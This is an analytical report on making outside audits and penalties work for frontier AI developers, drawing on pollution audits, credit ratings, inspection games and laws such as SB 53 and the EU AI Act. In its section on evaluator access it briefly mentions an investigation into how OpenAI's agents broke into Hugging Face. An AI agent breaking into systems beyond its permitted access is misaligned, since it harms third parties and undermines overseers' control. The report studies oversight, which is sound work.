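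The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system when the bonus for accuracy began, but this is weaker evidence of the bonus's effect because its timing wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues think some of the changes would fail alone. Auditors could take a higher fee and still invent their readings if nobody checked them, and repeat checks would do less good if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. They also warn that the experiment lasted only two years, and that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

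### Credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge how likely their securities were to default. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when securities backed by risky mortgages collapsed.

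A study of 30 years of ratings from Moody's, one of the largest agencies, found that default rates for the same grade differed widely between types of customer. Goff (2011), in *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most*, reports that no A-rated debt issued by countries had defaulted, compared with 1.8 per cent of A-rated corporate bonds and 27.2 per cent of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Countries and cities paid the agencies about half as much as the issuers of the riskier debt. According to Goff, Senator Carl Levin, who had led a Senate investigation of the crisis, said the study fitted the government's findings about the agencies' conflicts of interest.

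Moody's replied, in a statement published by Fortune (2011), that the study relied too heavily on an unprecedented fall in the quality of American housing debt. The objection is reasonable, since an honest agency could also have failed to foresee the crash. But Duflo and colleagues cite research on an agency whose internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the business-minded team that rated them. The gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so people inside the agency apparently had a more accurate view of the securities than its published ratings showed.

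Who pays a credit rating agency does not fully explain how strict or accurate its ratings are. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the corporate bond ratings of Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with those of three agencies paid by issuers. Of those three, Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones may still have improved its rivals' ratings. According to CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014), Standard & Poor's ratings responded more to changes in risk once Egan-Jones began covering the same companies.

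Investors have interests of their own, because anyone who owns a bond would like its rating to rise. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which graduate business students played rating analysts whose important client stood to gain from either a rise or a fall in a company's fortunes. Their ratings tended to favour the client's interests, though less so when the company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the ratings. The Gujarat system avoided this problem because a fund with no stake in the result paid the auditors.

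Corporate bond ratings may also be easier for outsiders to check than AI safety tests. Many outsiders can read a company's accounts and notice a foolish rating. Safety tests of a new AI model are more like ratings of the mortgage securities, which were new and complicated and which few buyers could assess for themselves.

### Who pays AI evaluators and who lets them in

Some of the leading evaluators don't take fees from developers. METR says it is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts large amounts of free use of those developers' models. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026, so the group is unlikely to need a developer's money soon.

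Other arrangements look more like the old system in Gujarat. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (one whose staff work inside the company with access much like an employee's). Anthropic will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. An unfavourable report could therefore cost Accenture much more than the audit fee. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

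Refusing the fee solves only part of the problem, because developers also control access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Evaluators who are invited have to consider whether they will be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*).

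METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, have described this pressure themselves. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents broke into Hugging Face, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. But according to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

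That admission is unusually candid, and it comes from evaluators who could risk offending a client. They may have softened the report purely for the public's benefit, since a harsh report that ended all such investigations would leave everyone knowing less. But readers can't tell how much they softened it.

### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, and that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not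 seek approval over whole reports, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is understandable, because a new evaluator might not recognise a trade secret. But it also means a new evaluator has to earn its independence from the company it is judging.

Even without a veto, a developer can influence a report by commenting on drafts. Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models and METR's review of it both went through several revisions as the two sides exchanged evidence. Such exchanges can correct mistakes, and METR disclosed this one, but someone who reads only the final versions can't see which side conceded. METR (2026) also sorts information about its funding and its relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality, so outsiders may not learn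 everything that would help them judge its independence.

### A small world

Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small pool of people. Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, says it has to compete with leading AI companies for staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that many experts hold shares in the developers. It recommends that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company they audit, that everyone else involved disclose theirs, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

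A waiting period can stop someone from writing a favourable report on a company and taking a job there a month later, but it won't change how evaluators think. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found that evaluators and developers' staff have close social ties and similar ideas about which risks matter, and they worry about a "monoculture". Their proposals would create a good deal of work for evaluation organisations like theirs, but the worry is reasonable, because three evaluators who trained together may all overlook the same danger.

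Evaluators also learn what to look for through contact with developers' staff. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an engineer who has seen colleagues dismissed may hesitate to tell an evaluator about a missing transcript.

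### What could carry over from Gujarat

Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit, whereas most evaluations of AI developers are voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Such a law would prevent a developer from avoiding scrutiny by not inviting auditors. But Gujarat had required audits for over a decade before the experiment, and a large share of them were false.

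Central payment would be the easiest remedy to copy, because there are few developers to collect from and an audit costs little compared with what they spend on a model. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund, governed by neither developers nor evaluators, that would collect the money and assign and pay the evaluators. They base the proposal partly on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which those companies fund through compulsory fees. The precedent is only partial, because the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party did not directly hire its auditor.

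Assignment by an outside body is also feasible, but it needn't be random. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of groups can examine a frontier developer. The main purpose is to stop the developer from picking a lenient evaluator or dismissing a strict one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes rotating assignments from a regulator's list among the proposals for keeping evaluators independent. Frequent rotation would waste the months an evaluator spends learning how a company works and would expose the company's secrets to more people. A fixed term of several years that the developer couldn't shorten or extend seems a better compromise.

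A second team could check some findings by rerunning a test on the same model, just as the colleges measured the same waste pipe. With few developers there would be few audits, but the checkers could sample individual findings instead. If five developers each had two audits a year, with 50 findings in each, rechecking a fifth of the findings would give 100 checks a year, enough to expose a habitually careless evaluator. The checkers would need to see the same secret material as the auditors, so developers would have to admit a second group of outsiders. But many of the most important findings are judgements, such as whether a company has considered the right threats, and a second opinion can't settle who was correct.

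For the same reason, I would copy the accuracy bonus only for tests that someone can repeat exactly. On tests that depend on judgement, it would reward evaluators for agreeing with each other, and they may already agree too easily.

The threat of losing a certificate would also be weaker for AI auditors than it was in Gujarat. The regulator there could do without one firm, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. A regulator with three qualified AI evaluators could hardly ban one of them until it had trained more. The existing groups are also small. When Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, the security specialist Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He compared them with the teams of examiners at large banks.

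AI developers' secrecy requires remedies that weren't needed in Gujarat, because an auditor can report how dirty a river is without revealing how a factory makes its dye. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict it once the evaluators find something worrying. A contract can secure access for one review, but only a law could give evaluators a right to return. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publish a shorter statement of what the evaluators examined, concluded and could not establish. A developer could then protect its secrets from competitors without hiding them from the regulator. The regulator would still have the evaluators' findings if the developer refused to let them return the following year.

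## When sanctions make safe conduct pay

An honest audit changes little if nobody acts on it. Gujarat's factories had little reason to correct small breaches because the regulator seldom punished them. An AI developer that expects no penalty for skipping a safety test likewise has little reason to run it.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer can save an amount c by cutting a safety step. With probability p, an authority discovers this and imposes a penalty F. Cutting the step then costs the company pF on average, so a company that cares only about money will comply if

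pF ≥ c

Suppose c is $50 million, which might be the cost of testing plus the income lost by delaying the model's release. If the fine is $1 million, the company saves $49 million by not complying, even if the authority is certain to catch it, so the fine can't deter it. If the fine is $600 million, the company will comply once p reaches 50/600, or 8.3 per cent.

That target is harder to meet than it may sound, because p is the chance that someone finds the breach, proves it and decides to punish it. Suppose inspectors examine half of all releases, notice a missing step 30 per cent of the time, and win a penalty in two cases out of three. Then p is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.67, or about 10 per cent, and the expected penalty is $60 million. If they noticed the missing step only 20 per cent of the time, the expected penalty would fall to $40 million and the company would skip the step.

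The company may also lose customers if the breach becomes public, and we can count that loss as part of F. But c can be much larger than the cost of a test. If releasing a model before a rival does is worth $2 billion, a $600 million fine won't make the company wait, even if detection is certain.

### The inspection game

In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling p, the chance of detection. Raising the fine costs a government almost nothing, while inspectors must be paid. But a government that saves money by setting enormous fines and inspecting rarely may not be able to keep p at the level it wants, because inspectors also respond to incentives.

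Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. A developer decides whether to comply or cheat, and an inspector decides whether to inspect, without either knowing what the other will do. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector $2 million and always uncovers cheating, and catching a cheat is worth $20 million to the inspector. With the same saving and fine as before, the payoffs in millions of dollars are:

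| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, inspector −2 | Developer 0, inspector 0 |
| Developer cheats | Developer −550, inspector 18 | Developer 50, inspector 0 |

If the developer always complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting. The developer would then cheat, inspection would become worthwhile again, and the developer would go back to complying. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. The inspector inspects 8.3 per cent of the time, which makes cheating and complying equally good for the developer. The developer cheats 10 per cent of the time, which gives the inspector a one-in-ten chance of gaining $20 million, just enough to cover the $2 million cost of inspecting.

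Doubling the fine to $1.2 billion saves the inspector money but doesn't make anyone safer. The inspector now needs to inspect only 4.2 per cent of the time to keep the developer indifferent between cheating and complying. The rate of cheating is still 10 per cent, because it depends on the inspector's costs and rewards, which haven't changed. If the larger fine led developers to cheat only 5 per cent of the time, an inspection would bring in $1 million on average and cost $2 million, so inspectors would cut back until cheating returned to 10 per cent.

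Real inspectors may take years to relax, and a new fine could reduce cheating in the meantime. But if inspectors can choose how often to inspect, the lasting way to reduce cheating is to change the inspectors' incentives. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the rate of cheating to 5 per cent. Giving inspectors a share of the fines would also work, but it would encourage them to punish trivial breaches.

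A government can avoid the problem by binding the inspector to a fixed inspection rate. Suppose the law requires the inspector to examine one release in ten, chosen at random after the developer has finished its tests. The expected penalty for cheating is then $60 million whatever the inspector prefers, so a developer that would save $50 million by cheating always complies. A larger fine also becomes useful, because at $1.2 billion the inspector could examine only one release in twenty and the expected penalty would be the same. The choice of release has to stay secret until the tests are finished, because a developer that knew which release the inspector would examine could cheat on the other nine.

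Inspections that make everyone comply are politically hard to sustain, because inspectors will find no violations year after year and someone will propose cutting their budget. For AI developers, it may be simplest to inspect every major release. Twenty inspections a year at $2 million each would cost $40 million, which is less than one developer saves by skipping one step in this example.

### Users as inspectors

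Users can also act as inspectors if they check a product and stop using it when they find something wrong. *Trust or Check?* models a population of users who deal repeatedly with developers of AI systems. Each developer is either safe, which costs it extra, or unsafe, which exposes it to punishment. Users can follow any of five strategies:

- Always use the AI, without checking.
- Never use it.
- Check every round, and use the AI only if it was safe the time before.
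- Start by checking every round, but after several safe rounds keep using the AI and check only occasionally, returning to constant checking after finding something unsafe.
- Start by checking every round, but after several unsafe rounds stop using the AI and check only occasionally, returning to constant checking after finding that it has become safe.

In the main examples, a developer earns 4 in each round that someone uses its system, safety costs it 0.5 a round, and each pairing lasts ten rounds. If the punishment for being unsafe is only 0.1 and users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one earns 3.5, so being unsafe is more profitable. If users check every time, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 once and then loses the customer, so it averages 0.39 a round over the ten rounds, far less than the safe developer's 3.5. Vigilant users can therefore make safety more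 profitable even when the official punishment is a fifth of what safety costs.

The model lets users and developers copy whichever strategies are doing well. It has three stable outcomes:

1. Developers are unsafe and nobody uses their systems. This is stable if unsafe AI does users more harm than good.
2. Developers are unsafe and everybody uses their systems without checking. This is stable if users still benefit from unsafe AI and the punishment is less than the cost of safety.
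3. Developers are safe and everybody uses their systems without checking. This is stable if the punishment is more than the cost of safety.

In the model, every unsafe developer with users receives the punishment, so the punishment corresponds to the expected penalty pF. The condition for the third outcome is therefore the same as the deterrence condition.

When unsafe AI harms its users, the first and third outcomes can both be stable, and a society may get stuck in the worse one. A developer without customers pays no fine, so any money it spends on safety is wasted. Leaving aside users who check, the model's equations imply that safety is profitable only if the share of people using AI exceeds the cost of safety divided by the punishment. That threshold is half of people with a punishment of 1 and a quarter with a punishment of 2. Larger punishments therefore make it easier to escape from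 a situation in which nobody trusts AI and developers have no reason to make it trustworthy.

The cost of checking matters as much. In one set of simulations, with the punishment at 0.1, developers quickly became safe when checking cost little. When each check cost 0.5, behavior cycled. Users stopped checking because developers were safe, developers became unsafe because nobody was checking, and users began to check again. When a check cost 1, a quarter of what a safe system was worth to its user, most users first adopted AI without checking, then gave it up after developers took advantage of them. Checking is a waste of money when everybody is honest, which causes the cycles just as it causes the cheating in the inspection game.

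In a second set of simulations, users and developers learned from their own trial and error. Safe conduct survived at higher checking costs than in the first set because some users kept checking occasionally, but it usually collapsed once a check cost 2. When users and developers experimented more often, 56 per cent of developers remained safe even at that cost.

These results support making AI systems cheaper to check, as the paper recommends. But the model assumes that a user who pays for a check learns whether the system is safe, and that unsafe AI affects the person who uses it. Neither assumption holds for the release promise, since users can't see the tests and most victims of a biological attack would not be customers. An AI model that could help a terrorist may still be an excellent product for the typical user. These are the conditions for the second outcome, where everybody uses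 an unsafe system unless the punishment exceeds the cost of safety.

### Whether anyone will impose the penalty

*Trust or Check?* takes it for granted that somebody will punish unsafe developers. An earlier model by some of the same researchers doesn't. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, added regulators who look after their own interests, as a private audit firm might if a government delegated enforcement to it. In their model, safe conduct pays only if

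fine × share of users who adopt AI × share of regulators who enforce the rules > cost of safety

If 80 per cent of users adopt AI and half the regulators enforce the rules, the fine has to be more than two and a half times the cost of safety.

But regulators in the basic model always do better by not enforcing the rules, because enforcement costs them money and they receive the same funding either way. Raising the fine on developers doesn't change the regulators' incentives.

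Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. This leads to some safe development, but it recreates the inspection game. If enforcement costs a regulator 1 and each catch earns it 5 after the cost of punishment, at least one developer in five must be unsafe for the regulator to recover the cost of enforcement, even if everybody uses AI.

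The other remedy was to let users see each regulator's reputation and refuse to use AI overseen by a bad one. In the model, regulators receive funding only when people use AI, so a regulator with a bad reputation loses its funding. Regulators therefore have a reason to enforce the rules even if no developer is cheating, as long as enforcement costs less than the funding they would lose. Like the fixed schedule, this works because the regulator's reward no longer depends on finding offenders.

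This may be hard to achieve in practice, because users would have to tell a strict regulator from a lax one, and most people know even less about regulators than about AI companies. A regulator whose income depended on how widely people used AI would also have a reason not to alarm them. A legislature that reviewed the regulator's work and controlled its budget might be a better judge than the public, provided it didn't treat a lack of convictions as a sign of failure.

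### The fines now in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

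SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If the company in our example had put the release promise in its framework and then tested the wrong version of its model, it would have broken the law, and a dishonest announcement would probably be a second violation. Together they could cost it $2 million. To reach $50 million, the attorney general would have to prove fifty violations and win the maximum for each. The law exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the company might escape punishment for the announcement if a manager's careless summary caused the mistake.

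The company also chooses what to promise in its framework. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety framework. A company that did this could put its demanding promises only in the main framework, where breaking them carries no fine.

New York's RAISE Act will have similar rules, but the penalties do not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state reduced these figures from $10 million and $30 million, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The legislature also dropped a stronger rule from the original bill, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk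 of critical harm, according to BillTrack50's summary.

The final law forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement only has to include details such as the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A company that fails to file will face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

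The European Union can impose much larger fines on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, its text of the relevant part of the AI Act, the maximum is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, the fine in the earlier example. The following table puts the maximum fines into the deterrence condition:

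| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to deter a $50 million saving | Largest saving the fine deters if the chance of detection is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No chance is high enough | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No chance is high enough | $100,000, then $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, for a company with a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 8.3 per cent | $60 million |

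Only the European fine can deter unsafe conduct that saves a company $50 million, and only if the company is large. If a company's turnover is below about $1.7 billion, 3 per cent of it is less than $50 million. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate to the breach, so it may impose far less than the maximum. If a company expected to pay $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to be 83 per cent to deter it.

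Europe's regulators have better means of detection than California's. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and test models itself, and a company that refuses access to its model faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it says it prefers to start with talks, and plans to use these powers where talks are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A company deciding whether to cut a safety step would care more about the size of that staff than about whether the maximum fine was 3 or 4 per cent.

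California relies more on insiders. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and requires large developers to let them report problems anonymously within the company. These rules could raise the chance of detection a good deal, but they can't make up for a fine as low as $1 million.

Even these state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

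### Harms that no company could pay for

The law can make a company pay for the harm it causes instead of setting a fine in advance. In *Agency Revisited*, Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2007) take the standard economic model of a principal who can't see how hard an agent works, and add a legal duty to pay compensation for any neglect that comes to light. In their model, the agent does best by working as hard as if the principal could see everything, so the principal can safely offer a fixed wage. They call this trust, but in this report's terms the principal is relying on the agent's fear of the law.

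The result depends on the agent being able to pay. No court can take more from a company than it owns, and shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Suppose a developer has assets of $200 billion, and releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would do $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $2 billion. But the company can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. A safety step that removed the risk for $500 million would bring the public a net gain of $1.5 billion, but the company would lose $300 million by taking it.

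Once a fine or award of damages is large enough to bankrupt a company, making it larger would make no difference. California's penalty is far below that point, at a thousandth of the smallest amount of property damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

Penalties for skipping a safety step have the advantage that an authority can impose them before any disaster happens. A fine of $600 million with an 8.3 per cent chance of detection will deter a company from skipping a step that costs $50 million, however many lives depend on it. But these fines also fail when the gain from cheating is large enough. At the same chance of detection, no fine can deter a company with $200 billion to lose from a breach worth more than about $17 billion. A company might value a breach at more than that if it believed its next model would put it permanently ahead of its rivals.

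Criminal penalties would reach executives personally. US congressman Ro Khanna called for them in September 2026, along with mandatory liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The prospect of prison may deter an executive who is willing to gamble with shareholders' money. But convicting anyone would be hard if the failure resulted from small mistakes by several people, none of whom lied.

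Compulsory insurance would help by making the developer pay for the risk before a disaster. An insurer that expected to lose $2 billion would charge at least that much, and the developer could save money by taking the $500 million safety step to lower its premium. But the insurer would have to be able to verify that the developer had taken the step, and no private insurer could pay $2 trillion if the disaster happened anyway. A $100 billion policy would still help by raising the sum at stake from $200 billion to $300 billion, but most of the harm would remain uninsured.

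Under a licence or any other system of prior approval, a company has to satisfy an authority before it can release a model, so enforcement doesn't depend on what the company can pay. Delay is also expensive. Suppose a test costs $50 million, a month's delay costs $500 million, and the authority has an even chance of noticing that the test is missing and holding back the model for a month. Skipping the test would then save the company $50 million but cost it $250 million on average. The authority still needs good inspectors, and it will sometimes hold back a harmless model.

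Approval before release comes too late for some dangers. Someone could steal a model's weights while the company is still testing it, or the company could use the model internally to attack a rival or build a more dangerous successor. To prevent these harms, an authority would need the power to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, not just the power to recall a product.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

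Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for such a power in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay in which he announced the delay to the company's next model. He wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants in a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

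1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they release a frontier model, start training one or begin to use it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outsiders it had authorised, would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, training or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees.
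4. Companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the agency could extend the wait.
5. Models that reached certain levels of ability would need matching safeguards, and the authorities could block training or deployment without them.

The power to block a model works even against companies that can't pay for the harm they might do. Embedded evaluators would raise the chance of detection, and the waiting period would give them time to find a problem before the model helped build the next one. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every regulation, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

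Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability and the states, but doubts that the risk assessments and audits would do much to constrain companies. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and he asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. This is a fair criticism of the first principle. It matters less where the authorities can withhold permission until a company with an evasive report writes a better one. But they would have to be willing to do this even to a large company with a popular model.

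Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks the regulator is the weak point. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks the rules would protect established companies, which can afford many lawyers. The 2024 model supports the first objection, because its regulators neglect their duties unless given a reason not to. Officials can also abuse a power to block. In Europe, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the Commission's fines, which partly guards against abuse, and an American law could give companies a similar right of appeal. The second objection is weaker for start-ups far behind the frontier, which the rules would not cover, but it applies to a company that is about to catch up.

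Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. A ban would be simpler to state than a system of approvals, but it would need just as much inspection. A company that expected an enormous advantage from secretly building a forbidden model would have a much larger c than one that skipped a test.

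Congress may not pass larger fines or a power to block models. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate from January 2027, and according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs there. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. 80,000 Hours sees some signs that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress could win that much support. Both would make breaches easier to discover. But without larger fines or a power to block models, a developer in California could still save $50 million by skipping a test, admit it, and pay a $1 million fine.

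## Whether monitoring drives out trust, and what developers should aim for

Amodei proposes giving evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which would let them watch AI developers far more closely than outsiders do now. A common worry is that this would destroy trust, which audits and fines can't replace. People argue that checking on someone means no longer trusting them, and that a company nobody trusts may stop trying to be trustworthy. This worry combines a claim about what trust is with a claim about how checking affects people, and the evidence for the two is quite different.

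### Whether you can trust someone you are checking

The saying could mean that nobody can trust and check at once, that checking shows a lack of trust, or that checking makes trust unnecessary. Suppose the company that made the release promise had invited auditors to watch its two safety tests.

The company can betray the auditors even while they are checking it, so trust and checking are compatible. Suppose it shows them a specially prepared copy of the model and sells a different one. They were relying on it to show them the real one, and it deceived them, which is a clear betrayal. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes an opposing view from the philosophical literature, called "anti-monitoring", that people you monitor can disappoint you but can't betray you. But anyone who monitors a capable organisation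 has to rely on it for something, which gives it an opportunity to betray them.

Whether monitoring conflicts with trust also depends on how trust is defined. For Nguyen, trusting something means not asking whether it will work, so checking rules out trust by definition. The same is partly true in *Trust or Check?*, which defines trust as reduced monitoring. But on Hawley's account, someone who believes that a company is committed to testing its model, and relies on the company to do so, trusts it even if she also reads the auditors' report. Psychologists often use a definition by Mayer and colleagues, quoted by Baltes and colleagues, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" it.

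Nickel describes two armed groups who trusted each other. When the French explorer La Salle reached an Illinois settlement, his men landed with guns ready, and young warriors on the far bank aimed their arrows. Two chiefs came forward with a calumet, a ceremonial pipe that both sides recognised as a sign of peace, and La Salle showed one of his own. Soon the hosts were feeding the French by hand. Neither side had much reason to think well of the other, but Nickel points out that either could have felt betrayed if the other had attacked or poisoned the food.

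Checking sometimes does show a lack of trust. If I follow you to the postbox to see whether you post my letter, you can fairly conclude that I doubted you. But if a charity has two people count every collection, an honest treasurer has no reason to take offence, because the charity would do the same whoever held the job. The company in our example invited its auditors, so it has little reason to feel insulted by the audit.

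People can lack trust in AI developers without distrusting them. Many have no settled view, and an audit may give them their first good reason to trust or distrust developers.

The remaining claim, that checking makes trust unnecessary, is largely right. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher O'Neill (2002) accepts that we don't need trust where we have guarantees or proofs. But she adds that no system of guarantees is complete, so at some point we have to trust. If a digital fingerprint shows that the model on sale is the one the company tested, the public needs little trust on that point, but it still has to trust someone about how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave. People can also keep trusting when they no longer need to, like a customer who counts her change in a shop she considers perfectly honest.

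### Being trusted as a reason to be reliable

Even if trust and checking are compatible, checking could weaken trust by removing one of the things that make people reliable. Philip Pettit describes one possibility in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet* (2004). On his account, trusting someone in the full sense means letting her see that you rely on her and expecting this to give her more reason to prove reliable.

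Relying openly on someone can give her a reason to help in two ways. A trustworthy person will treat your dependence on her as a reason in itself. Someone who isn't especially trustworthy may still want people to think well of her, and your open reliance shows her a good opinion that she will lose if she lets you down. So you can have reason to trust someone whose character you know little about, provided she cares what you think.

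Imagine a shopkeeper who gives a new assistant the keys after a week. He can't be sure that she is honest, but she is pleased that he treats her as if she were, and she would hate to prove him wrong. If he then put a camera over the till, she would get no credit for her honesty, because he would assume she was honest only because of the camera.

The desire for esteem, like concern for reputation, supports good conduct only if somebody sometimes checks. A developer who wants to be thought honest, but doesn't care about being honest, can skip testing the right model when nobody is watching. The desire for esteem is therefore not a reason to leave AI developers alone.

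Pettit doubted that people who know each other only through the Internet could trust each other in this way. The public has even less contact with the people who test a developer's models. The motive is more promising between those testers and the outside evaluators who examine their work, since a tester may care a good deal about what a skilled stranger thinks of it. An occasional check after the work is done would suit this motive better than constant supervision, because the tester could do well of her own accord and someone could still notice.

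### The hidden costs of control

Economists have tested whether controlling people makes them less willing to help the person in control. The best-known experiment is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). One player, the agent, began with 120 points, and the other, the principal, began with none. The agent could give away any number of points, and the principal received two for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice open or require a minimum gift, set at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group.

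A completely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if not. A principal who expected only selfish agents should therefore always impose the minimum. Real agents behaved differently:

| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift when the principal left the agent free | Average gift when the principal required the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
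| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Requiring agents to give at least 5 points halved the average gift and reduced the principal's income by about 26 points. Requiring at least 20 points made almost no difference. Most of the agents who responded badly said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

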